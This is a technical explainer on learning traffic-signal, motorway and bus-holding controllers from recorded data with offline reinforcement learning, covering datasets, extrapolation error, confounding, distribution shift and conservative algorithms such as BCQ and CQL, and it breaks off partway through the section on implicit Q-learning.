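# Learning traffic controllers from recorded data, and the steps from simulation to a limited live pilot

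## What does it mean to learn a traffic controller from recorded data?

A traffic controller is a rule that maps road sensor readings to a control action, such as a green time at a junction or a speed limit on a motorway. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a rule step by step, using a numerical reward that follows each action.

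Most of that learning has taken place in simulated traffic. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses the records that road authorities and bus operators already keep. The program receives a fixed history of situations, actions and results, and has to find a better rule without trying anything out on the road or in a simulator. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what the records contain, which is often less than one might expect.

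### What there is to control, and what controls it now

Most of the research has been on traffic signals. A signal divides the time at a junction among phases, which are groups of compatible movements that get green together. A ramp meter is a signal on a motorway entrance that lets vehicles in a few at a time to keep merging traffic from congesting the motorway. Variable speed limits regulate the traffic already on the motorway. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, 67 gantries about half a mile apart can show changing limits along 17 miles of road, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (2025). A controller can also directly set the speed of automated cars within the traffic.

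A late bus finds more passengers at the next stop, takes longer to load them and falls further behind. The bus after it finds fewer passengers and catches up, until it is right behind the late bus. To prevent this, an operator can use bus holding, which means keeping the following bus at a stop briefly after boarding has finished. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) set out to learn the holding times for a 43-stop route in Chengdu, China, from the kind of GPS log that bus operators already collect.

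*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) divides the signal controllers now in use into three types by how far they respond to traffic. Fixed-time control follows a timetable that engineers work out from past traffic counts, with different plans for different hours and weekdays. Actuated control uses detectors and simple rules to extend a green light while vehicles keep coming, or to end it early. Adaptive control continually adjusts the signal timings. Its best-known systems, SCOOT and SCATS, change the cycle length, the split of green time within the cycle and the offset between neighbouring junctions.

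How much a learned controller appears to improve traffic depends on the type of controller it is compared with. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) simulated a junction in Kuwait and compared a learned controller with a fixed timetable and with an actuated rule. The actuated rule gives 15 seconds of green to an empty approach and 60 seconds to one with 50 or more halted vehicles, and interpolates in between, so an approach with 20 halted vehicles gets 33 seconds. The learned controller cut average delay by 46% against the timetable and by 34% against the actuated rule. Kwesiga and colleagues point out that many studies report only the comparison with fixed timing, although actuated control is the prevailing practice.

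Any of these controllers can leave a record that another might learn from. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the record, whether a timetable, an adaptive system or a human operator.

### One junction in the terms of reinforcement learning

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of learned signal control, sets out the standard terms for a single junction. The state is a numerical description of the traffic at one moment. The action is the signalling decision, and the reward is a number that measures how well that decision turned out. The policy is the controller itself, the rule that picks an action for each state.

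*A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies a junction in Zhuzhou, China, with 17 lanes and four phases. The basic state consists of 34 numbers. For each lane, it records how many vehicles passed in five minutes and how many were within 150 metres of the stop line. An action consists of five numbers, the cycle length and the share of green for each phase.

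The example below uses the same format for a junction small enough to show the whole record, with one lane on each of four approaches and only two phases. The figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| State, measured 07:55–08:00 | Vehicles past the stop line: north 42, south 38, east 61, west 57. Vehicles within 150 m: north 5, south 4, east 6, west 6 |
| Action, in force 08:00–08:05 | Cycle of 90 seconds; 40% of the green to north–south, 60% to east–west |
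| Reward, for 08:00–08:05 | −21, because the average vehicle lost 21 seconds |
| Next state, measured 08:00–08:05 | Vehicles past the stop line: north 40, south 41, east 66, west 60. Vehicles within 150 m: north 5, south 5, east 7, west 6 |

A policy that looked only at the next reward would make poor decisions. More green for east–west might lower the average delay until 08:05 and leave a north–south queue that takes half an hour to clear. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the value function Q, the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy π. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

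Q(s, a) = average of [ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Kwesiga and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a delay twelve decisions ahead counts about 89% as much as a delay now. If the average delay at a junction stays at 21 seconds forever, Q is −21/(1 − 0.99), or −2,100. Suppose another timing gives an average delay of 22 seconds in the coming interval and 20 seconds in every later one. Its Q is −22 + 0.99 × (−2,000), or −2,002, so it is the better choice even though its first interval is worse.

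No record runs for ever, and learning methods get around this by tying each state to the next one:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here s′ is the next state. The program adjusts its estimate of Q until the two sides agree as closely as possible over all the records, and shifts the policy towards actions with a higher Q. Each record contains s, a, r and s′ but not the value of the policy's next action, π(s′), so the program has to take that value from its current estimate of Q.

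Within this scheme, studies differ in what the controller decides and what it is rewarded for. In an earlier survey that Chen and colleagues draw on, 62% of studies let the controller choose the next phase and its duration, and 32% let it adjust a cycle. About 30% used queue length as the reward and 13% used vehicle delay. These choices determine what a usable record must contain. A log of five-minute timing plans is enough for the Zhuzhou design. The controller of Kwesiga and colleagues picks the next pair of phases from eight possible pairs whenever the current green may end, so a comparable log would need an entry for each of those moments, including the number of vehicles in each lane.

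### Live, simulated or recorded experience

The most direct way to gather experience is to let the program run the junction, try out timings and observe the results, but drivers would bear the effects of its mistakes. Alsaqabi's controller needed 500,000 training steps, each a choice of a green lasting 15 to 60 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of yellow. On a real street, this would take between 104 days and a full year of continuous experiment, much of it with bad timings. For buses, Shen and colleagues expect passenger complaints and higher operating costs before a live learner performs well.

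This is why simulators are appealing. The most popular one in this field is SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program that moves each vehicle individually by rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes. The learning program reads the state of the simulated junction, sets the signals, lets the traffic run and measures the delay. At the end of an episode, it updates the policy and starts again. Training commonly takes thousands of episodes, and the constant exchange between the two programs slows it down. CityFlow, a simulator written for reinforcement learning, simplifies the traffic and runs about 20 times as fast as SUMO. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 was trained in a simulator and then put directly on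 the road, with safety rules around it. A policy trained this way can perform worse on the road than in the simulator.

A program can learn from a fixed record without a live experiment or a simulator. It trains repeatedly on the same stored records, which contain no outcomes for signal timings that were never used.

Published work on this approach still relies on simulators for its data, though. Li and colleagues had seven days of real observations from Zhuzhou. They trained a model to copy the observed signal timings, let it run a SUMO version of the junction for 100 simulated days, and used the output as their fixed record, because collecting that much real data would have cost too much. Shen and colleagues trained their bus controller on 50 simulated morning peaks of two hours each. They fitted the travel times between stops to real GPS data, but had no data on where passengers get off,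 so they took those proportions from an earlier paper. In both studies the learning program had no access to the simulator during training, so the methods are offline in the strict sense. But the records are only as realistic as the simulators that produced them, and both studies tested their controllers in the same simulators.

The word "offline" has several meanings. Alsaqabi describes training "offline using episodic interaction with the simulation environment", which is SUMO. Here "offline" means only that training ends before the controller goes into service and that the policy stays frozen afterwards. In machine learning, a program that can try an action and observe the outcome is learning online, whether the street is real or simulated, so "simulator-trained" would be a more exact name for Alsaqabi's controller. Traffic engineers also speak of designing fixed-time plans offline, meaning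 at a desk from old counts. The quickest way to classify a paper is to check whether the program could choose new actions during training and observe their outcomes.

### What the records contain

The standard sensor is the inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road surface that detects vehicles passing over it. California's Performance Measurement System (PeMS) collects data from more than 18,000 detector stations with loops, radar and magnetometers. It samples them every 30 seconds and aggregates the samples into five-minute intervals, according to the survey *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2021). Other authorities keep less detailed data. For example, the Kuwaiti counts used in Alsaqabi's simulation are hourly.

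Recorded data is sometimes less detailed than what the sensor can measure. The radar units along Interstate 24 can measure the speed of individual vehicles, but their operators have set them to report 30-second averages for each lane, to match older equipment elsewhere in Tennessee. The cameras in Zhuzhou provide five-minute totals of vehicle flow and, every five seconds, a count of the vehicles within their 150-metre range.

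The most detailed record of what a signal did comes from the controller in the roadside cabinet. Many controllers now log a line, time-stamped to the nearest tenth of a second, whenever a light changes or a detector switches on or off. *A Methodology and Case Study*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), counts 101 types of event in the common format. Such a log captures the control action exactly. These logs are fairly recent. Most older adaptive systems used similar data internally but did not report them, and it took until 2016 for all the major US manufacturers to offer logging in at least one model.

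Bus GPS logs give positions at short intervals and, for most trips, the arrival and departure times at each stop. If the operator never held a bus, the logs contain no holding action, so anyone who wants to learn from them has to reconstruct the action.

Vehicle trajectories are the richest and scarcest kind of data. Drones or roadside cameras film the traffic, and software extracts the path of every vehicle. For *FLUID* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues flew a drone over three signalised junctions in Xuancheng, China, while observers on the ground filmed the lights. The dataset covers about five hours at ten frames per second and includes more than 20,000 road users and the matching signal states. *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) lists about a million vehicle trajectories from 20 junctions in Songdo, South Korea, and 13,500 from four junctions in Aachen, Germany. The Aachen junctions have no signals,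 so there were no controller actions to record. For motorways, *I-24 MOTION* (2023) released ten days of trajectories from Interstate 24, mostly covering four hours each morning.

### Public datasets, and whether they include the action

Researchers assembled most of the large public datasets for forecasting the next traffic count, which doesn't require a record of what the signals or ramp meters were doing. *LargeST* (2023), drawn from PeMS, has five years of five-minute counts from 8,600 motorway sensors, or about 4.5 billion readings, but no control actions. The set of sensors in a long archive can also change over time. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (2026) keeps a separate catalogue of the California network for each year because sensors join, drop out and return.

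Research on signal control has standard datasets from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou, which papers usually call "real-world" data. *Learning Phase Competition for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) explains that they began as records from surveillance cameras near junctions, which hold the camera's location, the time a vehicle arrived and information about the vehicle. In the form that *DynSTGAT* (2021) uses, each vehicle has just an origin road, a departure time and a destination road. A simulator sends the vehicles out at those times and generates everything that happens next, including the signals. *LLMLight* (2023), for example, runs them in CityFlow, with 12 junctions for Jinan and 16 for Hangzhou, and most runs last an hour. The demand in these experiments is real, but the data don't include the lights that drivers in Jinan actually faced, so nobody can use the files as they stand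 for offline reinforcement learning.

A few public sources do include signal actions. Utah's transport department runs a web portal with event logs and lane-by-lane counts. *On How Traffic Signals Impact the Fundamental Diagrams of Urban Roads* (2025) uses Salt Lake City data from this portal. A live feed on opendata.swiss gives the percentage of green time for each lane.

| Dataset | Content | Resolution | Extent | Control action |
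|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LargeST* | Motorway vehicle counts | 5 minutes | 8,600 sensors, 2017–2021 | None |
| Jinan and Hangzhou | Origin, departure time and destination | One entry per vehicle | 12 and 16 junctions, mostly one hour | None |
| *I-24 MOTION* | Motorway trajectories | Continuous path of each vehicle | 10 days, mostly 4 hours each | None |
| *FLUID* | Junction trajectories | 0.1 second | 3 junctions, about 5 hours | Signal states |
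| Utah portal | Signal events and lane counts | Individual events | Junctions in Utah | Signal states |
| opendata.swiss | Length of queue spillback, green percentage and others | Live feed | Per lane | Share of green |

### Few samples, and often no reward

Even a complete record is small by the standards of machine learning. Li and colleagues calculate that a month of five-minute steps at one junction yields about 8,600 pairs of state and action, far fewer than the usual test problems for offline reinforcement learning provide. Their seven real days contain 2,016 steps, and the 100 simulated days contain 28,800. Alsaqabi's program made 500,000 decisions in simulation, which would take almost five years to collect at 8,600 a month.

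Finer logging helps less than one might expect from the volume of data. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) cites an estimate of 19 megabytes a day for the event log of one fully equipped junction, or about 570 megabytes a month. With a 90-second cycle, that month contains only 28,800 cycles. Traffic is also much the same from one Tuesday morning to the next, so there are even fewer distinct situations.

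The gap in the reward is harder to deal with. Queue length and delay are the natural measures of how well a signal works, and a simulator can calculate both directly, but they are hard to observe on the street. Delay is the difference between a vehicle's actual travel time and the time it would have needed on an empty road, so measuring it requires following the vehicle from one point to another. A loop detects a vehicle only while it is over the coil. An event log can show that a car is waiting at the stop line, because the detector there stays on, but not how many cars are behind it or how long they have been there. FHWA notes that direct measurement generally requires travel times from an external source, which can be expensive.

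Cameras cover a longer stretch of road, but their range is still limited. If each stationary vehicle takes up 7.5 metres, the figure that Li and colleagues use, a camera that covers 150 metres of lane can count at most 20 queued vehicles. The count is therefore least reliable when the junction is most congested, which is when a good controller would matter most. To compensate, Li and colleagues infer queues and delay from the flows and counts.

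Simulation studies can easily hide this problem. Alsaqabi presents the Kuwaiti controller as one that works with the aggregate counts from existing road sensors. Yet the state it receives at each decision includes the number of halted vehicles and the cumulative waiting time in every lane. SUMO supplies both, but sensors that only count passing vehicles would not provide either directly.

Some cities publish these quantities. The City of Tampere's *Tampere Traffic Lights API* (2017) provides traffic volume, queue, waiting time and congestion from the Finnish city's signals. Its list of contents does not mention signal timings, so the reward is available but the action is missing. The Swiss feed is closer to a full record because it reports how far the queue has spilled back in each lane and the share of time the lane had a green light.

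## Why does a policy fail when it leaves the recorded data?

A controller trained on a complete record can still perform worse than the controller that produced the record. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) demonstrated this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, using a simulated one-legged robot that has to learn to hop. Two programs ran the same learning algorithm and trained on the same data, but only the first controlled the robot, storing every step as training data for both. In every trial, the second program ended up performing far worse than the first.

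In another test, a program was given a million recorded steps from an expert, a robot that already hopped well. The program soon favoured actions that the expert had not taken, and it failed to learn. Fujimoto and colleagues called the cause extrapolation error, meaning that the program gives unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that are missing from the data. Data from a traffic signal that has run the same timetable for years lack many such combinations.

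### How the error arises and grows

The trouble starts in the update rule. A program that searches for the best policy assumes that the controller will take the highest-valued action at the next step, so it moves its estimate towards a target that contains a maximum:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum covers every action a′ available to the controller in the next state s′. In the invented record of the two-phase junction, r is −21 and s′ is the traffic measured from 08:00 to 08:05. The log records which plan the signal ran next, but not how any other plan would have performed in that traffic. Calculating the maximum still requires a value for each of those other plans, so the program uses estimates from a neural network fitted to other situations.

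Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, and they may well be right on average. But the highest estimate tends to be too high, because a plan is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated. Suppose five plans are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.163, so the highest estimate is too high by about 1.163 × 4, or 4.65, on average.

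The program discounts this inflated value and builds it into the estimate for the earlier state, which then serves as a target for the state before that. If the same error recurs at each update, the bias b grows by a simple rule:

new b = γ · (b + 4.65)

With γ at 0.95, the bias is 4.4 after one update, 8.6 after two and 35 after ten. With more updates, it approaches 0.95 × 4.65 / 0.05, or about 88. At a junction where the average vehicle always loses 21 seconds, the true Q is −420. A bias of 88 raises this to −332, the correct value for a junction where the average loss is 16.6 seconds.

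Errors in the estimated values of actions tend to be larger where data are scarce, as *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. These uneven errors can change how the actions rank, whereas the same bias in every estimate would leave the ranking and the policy unchanged. Suppose the program knows the value of the recorded plan almost exactly. Four other plans are each 2 points worse, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4. Each of the four then has a 31% chance of looking better than the recorded plan, and there is a 77% chance that at least one does and the program gives up the best plan for a worse one.

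Value estimates can be less stable in practice than in this calculation. Neural networks give similar values to similar inputs, so raising the value of a recorded action also raises the values of similar unrecorded actions, which then raise the next target. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes this loop and says it gets worse when there is little data. In the robot experiments, the value estimates were unstable or diverged.

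Learning by trial and error involves the same maximum and the same kind of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the offline problem as this overestimation plus a second difficulty, which is that the chosen action may lie outside the data. In a simulator, the program would try the overrated plan, observe a longer delay than it expected and lower its estimate. With a fixed record, it can't try the plan, so it can't correct the estimate this way.

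More records of the same kind remove only part of the error. They help where the program has too few examples to judge how traffic usually develops after a given action. They also help somewhat with situations that are rare in the record, which the program can weight more heavily in training. But *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that no weighting can restore combinations of situation and action that are absent from the record. The network itself also causes some of the error. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that if the network cannot represent the target values, the resulting bias stays however much data there is. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that repeated updates can diverge even with unlimited data and a set of candidate functions that includes the correct one. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace this to the moving target,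 because the program may have to fit intermediate values that none of its candidate functions can match.

### Measuring coverage

Researchers have a formal measure of how well a record suits a new policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the new policy would spend in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the record with the same state and action. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

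C = max over all s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

The coefficient C is finite only if the record contains every combination the new policy would use, a condition called overlap. If any combination is missing, μ is zero there and C is infinite.

Jiang and Xie show that, under suitable assumptions about the candidate functions, the error in a policy's estimated value has an upper bound proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded steps and C is larger when the data cover the policy's choices less well. Suppose the new policy always uses a plan that the old controller chose 2% of the time in the same traffic, and everything else matches. Then C is 50, and the same guarantee takes 50 times as much data as it would for the old controller itself. The 8,600 five-minute steps in a month would therefore give the same guarantee for the new policy as 172 steps would for the old controller.

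*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the classical form of this idea to Munos and Szepesvári (2008). It also reports a sharper 2021 result for problems with a limited number of states. The data needed grows in proportion to C if C is finite for the best policy, but if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy.

Jiang and Xie are somewhat less pessimistic. A cautious algorithm can still compete with any policy that the record covers, and one of those may be better than the old controller even if the algorithm can't find the best policy. Data on similar actions can also substitute for missing data if the value function has a simple enough form. For example, a program might reasonably infer the effect of 33 seconds of green from records of 30 and 35.

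This kind of inference is riskier here than in ordinary prediction. If an outcome depends linearly on d features, a predictor needs little more than examples that vary in all d directions. Che describes a theorem by Wang and colleagues (2021) showing that the same condition is far from enough for offline reinforcement learning. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows like (d/2)^H, where H is the number of consecutive decisions. With ten features and an hour of five-minute decisions, that is 5¹², or about 244 million. The theorem concerns a problem built to be hard, and a real junction is probably easier, but it shows that varied data is not always enough.

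*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that C is impossible to compute exactly from data, because it depends on the best policy, which the program is still trying to find. An engineer can still look for obvious zeros in the recorded data.

### A timetable leaves no alternatives to learn from

Fixed-time control produces many such zeros. For example, a junction might run a 90-second cycle every weekday from 07:00 to 09:00, with 40% of the green for north–south. Five years of records would contain about 1,300 of these mornings and more than 31,000 five-minute steps, all with the same action. These records are strong evidence of how the 40% plan performs in the morning peak, including on wet days and at the start of term, but they contain no evidence of how 50% would perform.

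The program will still estimate the delay under the 50% plan. If the timetable gives north–south half of the green at midday, when there is less traffic, the network may base its morning estimate on the short midday delays and recommend a plan that nobody has tried in heavy traffic. Another five years of morning data would not help, because it would contain only the same plan.

Deliberate variation in the recorded data would help. Jiang and Xie mention that operators of simpler one-step decision systems often add a small amount of random choice so that the data can later be used to evaluate other policies. A city could likewise vary the length of its green lights by a few seconds at random. The data would then cover timings close to the present ones, but not a radically different plan.

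Actuated and adaptive controllers vary their timings, but the variation in their logs is less useful than it seems because these controllers follow rules. If the recorded state includes everything the rule used, the same state always comes with the same action, and there is again no overlap. If the recorded state is coarser, such as five-minute totals where the controller used individual detections, the same state appears with several different actions, but the choice between them depended on information missing from the record.

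The bus logs that Shen and colleagues used are even more extreme because they come from normal operation without any holding, so the method has to treat chance delays as if they were holds.

### When the reason for an action is missing

When an operator overrides a timetable, the log may contain the override but not the reason for it. Suppose a junction near a stadium has a standard plan and an event plan. At 21:55 the detectors count the same traffic on match days as on other evenings, because the crowd is still inside the stadium. An operator who knows the fixture list switches to the event plan only on match days. The figures below are invented, and only those in bold are recorded.

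| Evening | Share of evenings | Average delay, standard plan | Average delay, event plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | **20 seconds** | 24 seconds |
| Match | 10% | 60 seconds | **45 seconds** |

The event plan reduces delay by 15 seconds on match days and would add 4 seconds on other days. If the signal used it every evening, average delay would rise by about 2 seconds. In the record, however, delay is 25 seconds longer under the event plan in what looks like the same traffic. A program that chooses plans by their recorded delay will therefore drop the event plan, and the next match crowd will wait 60 seconds instead of 45. Data from ten times as many evenings would make the 25-second estimate more precise without correcting the error.

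Statisticians call this confounding, which means that some factor influences both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that if the factor is missing from the data, the effect of the action generally cannot be determined without further assumptions or outside information. This problem is separate from extrapolation error, since both plans in the example have plenty of data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) observes that most research on offline reinforcement learning addresses only distribution shift and ignores hidden confounders.

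*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that standard methods can fall short of the best policy when a hidden factor is present, and that adding records from a competent controller does not help. The same is true of a well-known offline algorithm designed to keep the values of unrecorded actions low.

The time of day can also confound the recorded data. Timetables tend to run long cycles in the rush hour, when delays would be high under any plan, so a program trained without the hour will associate long cycles with long delays. Adding the hour to the state solves this but brings back the coverage gap, because the timetable has only one action at any given hour.

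Analysts can often adjust for a confounding factor if it was measured. *A Causal Inference Approach to Eliminate the Impacts of Interfering Factors* (2023) evaluates a new signal system that went into service around a holiday season, when traffic was unusual. It uses matching, which compares periods with similar conditions before and after the change. The matched comparison showed that average speeds rose westbound and fell eastbound. Analysts can't match periods on a factor that was never logged, such as a phone call from the police.

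An analyst can at least ask how strong hidden factors would have to be to overturn a result. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) expresses this strength as a number, Γ. A value of 1 means that the recorded state fully accounts for how the old controller chose its actions, and higher values allow for more hidden influence. The record does not contain Γ, so someone who knows the control room has to judge its value.

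*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), which is about industrial process control, assumes that a log may mix manual operation and automatic supervision in unknown proportions. Signal logs from a busy control room are probably similar, but traffic research has not really faced this problem yet because of the data it uses. In *OffLight*, Bokade and Jin (2024) trained signal controllers on a mixture of records from fixed-time, rule-based, learned and random controllers. The variety is realistic, but all the records came from a simulator with no human operator.

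### Demand that no longer matches the record

Recorded data can also go out of date. Engineers have long known this problem as the ageing of signal plans, and it affects fixed timetables as well as learned controllers. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible changes into types. In covariate shift, the controller meets traffic that was rare in its training data, but any given state still develops as it did before. In concept shift, the same sensor readings lead to something different. For example, ten waiting vehicles may be the tail of a short queue on one day and, after a crash upstream, the front of a long one on another. The paper also lists label shift, a change in how often each output is the right one.

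A shift in traffic is easy to miss when the total volume barely changes. Taschin and colleagues took counts for a junction in Orem, Utah, from the state's public portal. The junction handled 1,236 vehicles between 8 and 9 in the morning and 1,251 between 2 and 3 in the afternoon, but one of its eight movements rose from 65 vehicles to 288, and another fell from 218 to 101.

Traffic engineers compare two hourly flows A and B with the GEH statistic, √(2(A − B)²/(A + B)), and usually accept values below 5. The statistic is 0.4 for the Orem totals but 16.8 for the movement that grew from 65 to 288.

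Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, used this statistic to warn when a controller may perform poorly in new traffic. They divide an hour into five-minute intervals and count, for each movement, the intervals in which two traffic scenarios differ by more than the threshold. To test the measure, they simulated 20 scenarios at one junction, each with 4,000 vehicles spread differently over the movements. They prepared a learned controller and an actuated one for each scenario and ran every controller in all 20. Travel times tended to increase with the distance between the scenario being run and the one the controller was prepared for.

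The relationship was stronger for the learned controller. Taschin and Tonguz suggest that learned controllers fit one traffic pattern closely and so degrade more sharply when it changes. That is plausible, but a stronger correlation does not by itself show a larger loss in performance. An agency could use the measure without knowing whether this explanation is right, since the measure requires only turning counts and can flag when current traffic differs from the recorded traffic.

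A controller can perform much worse when traffic changes. In another simulation, Taschin and colleagues took a controller trained for one traffic pattern and ran it in five others without retraining. In one of them, travel times were slightly shorter than with a controller trained for that pattern. In the other four, they were between 7% and 66% longer, with the largest increase when total traffic had grown by 30%. These controllers had learned in a simulator, but a policy learned from a fixed record is also fitted to past traffic.

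Whether more data would help depends on what has changed. If the record covers only spring and summer, adding a winter improves it, and adding a second winter improves it further. After a new housing estate or a permanent road closure, more records from before the change help little, and the program needs new ones. Roadworks and crashes are harder because each is different and there are few of each kind. They also cause concept shift, so the log has to mark the periods they affected. Otherwise the program averages over open and blocked roads and learns a response that suits neither.

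### Traffic that the new policy creates

Traffic changes for outside reasons, but a controller in closed-loop operation also changes it. Suppose the old timetable never let the queue on a side street grow beyond ten vehicles. A new policy that gives the main road more green may produce a queue of 25, and the record contains nothing about how such a queue clears or whether it blocks the junction behind it. Even the old timetable's green times are then untested, because the record includes them only with short queues.

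Small departures add up quickly. A policy that takes an unrecorded action at only 5% of its five-minute steps has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in an hour. Fujimoto and colleagues also attribute the gap in the robot experiment with two programs to differences between the states that the two initial policies would reach, which were enough to spoil the learning.

More data from the old controller would help little, because that controller keeps preventing the states missing from the data. A well-run junction therefore produces a narrower range of recorded states than a badly run one, and a program may learn more about long queues from a week when a faulty detector disrupted the signals than from a year of smooth operation.

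Recorded data covers a smaller share of the possible joint actions as the number of junctions grows. Bokade and Jin simulated the Jinan and Hangzhou networks and a third in Manhattan, with the controller choosing a phase for every signal every five seconds. If each signal has four phases to choose from, the 12 Jinan signals have 4¹², or about 16.8 million, joint actions. For each controller and level of demand, Bokade and Jin collected 100 simulated hours of data, which contain 72,000 joint decisions. With four phases per signal, the number of joint actions for Manhattan's 196 junctions has 119 digits.

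Most of these combinations don't matter separately, because signals a long way apart hardly affect each other within a few minutes. A program can concentrate on neighbouring junctions, which have a manageable number of combinations. Even there, Bokade and Jin warn that historical data may not include the best ways of coordinating. If two neighbouring signals have always run independently, a longer log will contain more chance alignments of their greens but rarely a sustained green wave, so more data of the same kind helps, but slowly.

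Drivers also respond to a new controller. If it shortens the delay on one road, some drivers will switch to that road over the following days and weeks, and part of the gain may disappear. The recorded data comes from drivers who had settled into their routes under the old timings. More data from that period would show the same habits, so the new ones can only be observed after the change.

Jiang and Xie report that, in games between two players with opposed interests, data on both players' best strategies are not enough to find those strategies. The data must also show what happens when either player deviates while the other does not. Drivers and signals are not strictly opponents, so the theorem does not apply directly, but a record from one signal timetable has much the same gap. Simulation studies often avoid the issue. Taschin and Tonguz gave every vehicle a fixed route, so their 20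 scenarios include changes in demand but no drivers who change route in response to the signals.

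## Which algorithms limit the failure, and what have they achieved on traffic signals?

Offline methods limit how far a policy can rely on guesses about signal timings that nobody has tried. Some restrict the policy, while others lower the estimated value of untried actions or leave those actions out of the calculation. In simulated traffic, these methods have clearly improved on weak controllers, but there is much less evidence that they improve on good ones.

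### Three green times, one of them never recorded

Suppose a junction can give its north–south road 20, 30 or 40 seconds of green. The record contains 100 intervals with nearly the same morning traffic. The old controller gave 20 seconds of green in 80 of them, and the delay averaged 30 seconds per vehicle. It gave 30 seconds of green in the other 20 intervals, and the delay averaged 24 seconds. It never gave 40 seconds, which would have left the side street too little green and raised the average delay to 35 seconds. Assume for simplicity that each choice affects only its own interval. Q is then the average reward, −30 for the 20-second green and −24 for the 30-second green.

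Ordinary Q-learning also has to assign a value to the 40-second green, which nobody has tried. A straight line through the two recorded averages gives −18, the highest of the three values, so the program picks 40 seconds.

Behaviour cloning avoids this by ignoring the rewards. It trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state, by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the record. Here it learns that the old controller chose 20 seconds 80% of the time, so it picks 20 seconds, which gives a delay of 30. Cloning is the natural baseline for offline methods, because a method that can't beat it has gained nothing from the rewards.

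Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) uses the rewards but restricts the choice of action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed it as a remedy for the extrapolation error they had found. A second network, G, estimates how likely the old controller was to take each action. Kunjir and Chawla (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, give the rule for a fixed list of actions. The policy takes the action with the highest Q among those that satisfy

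G(a|s) / (largest G in that state) > τ

In the example, the ratios are 1 for a 20-second green, 0.25 for 30 seconds and 0 for 40. With a threshold τ of 0.1, BCQ can choose either of the two recorded greens, and it picks 30 seconds. A threshold of 0.3 excludes the 30-second green as too rare, so BCQ picks 20 seconds, as cloning does.

TD3+BC adds a cloning term to an existing algorithm called TD3. It suits actions on a continuous scale, such as a green time in seconds, and looks for the policy that maximises

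average of [ λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

where a is the recorded action and λ balances the two terms. The squared term alone would settle at 22 seconds, the average recorded green. The estimated Q then pulls the policy upwards, and a large enough λ would take it all the way to 40.

### Lower values, or no values at all, for untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the values. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error, with a weight α:

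loss = α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average recorded Q(s, a) ] + ½ · average (Q(s, a) − target)²

The sum covers every available action, so the logarithm is close to the highest Q among them, whether or not that action appears in the record. Training pushes this value down and pushes the values of recorded actions up. For the 40-second green, no recorded delay pulls the other way, and its value sinks until it no longer matters. A recorded action settles at

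Q = r − α · (p/β − 1)

where r is its average recorded reward, β is its share of the record and p is its share when the program weights each action by exp Q. With α at 1, the 20-second green ends up at −29.2 and the 30-second green at −27.3, so CQL picks 30 seconds.

The penalty lowers the estimated value of a good action more if that action is rare in the record. If α is above 3.2, the estimate for the 30-second green drops below that for the 20-second green, and CQL goes back to choosing the 20-second green, as the old controller usually did. Measuring the delay in minutes instead of seconds, with α still at 1, has the same effect, so a value of α from one study may not suit another. CQL's guaranteed lower bound applies to the average value of the policy. With this loss, it can't hold for every action, since the estimate for the 20-second green ends slightly above its recorded average of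 −30. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing CQL's estimates as guaranteed lower bounds on the true values.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never computes a value for an unrecorded action. It replaces the maximum in the update with V(s), a kind of average over the recorded actions that leans towards the better ones:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · V(s′)

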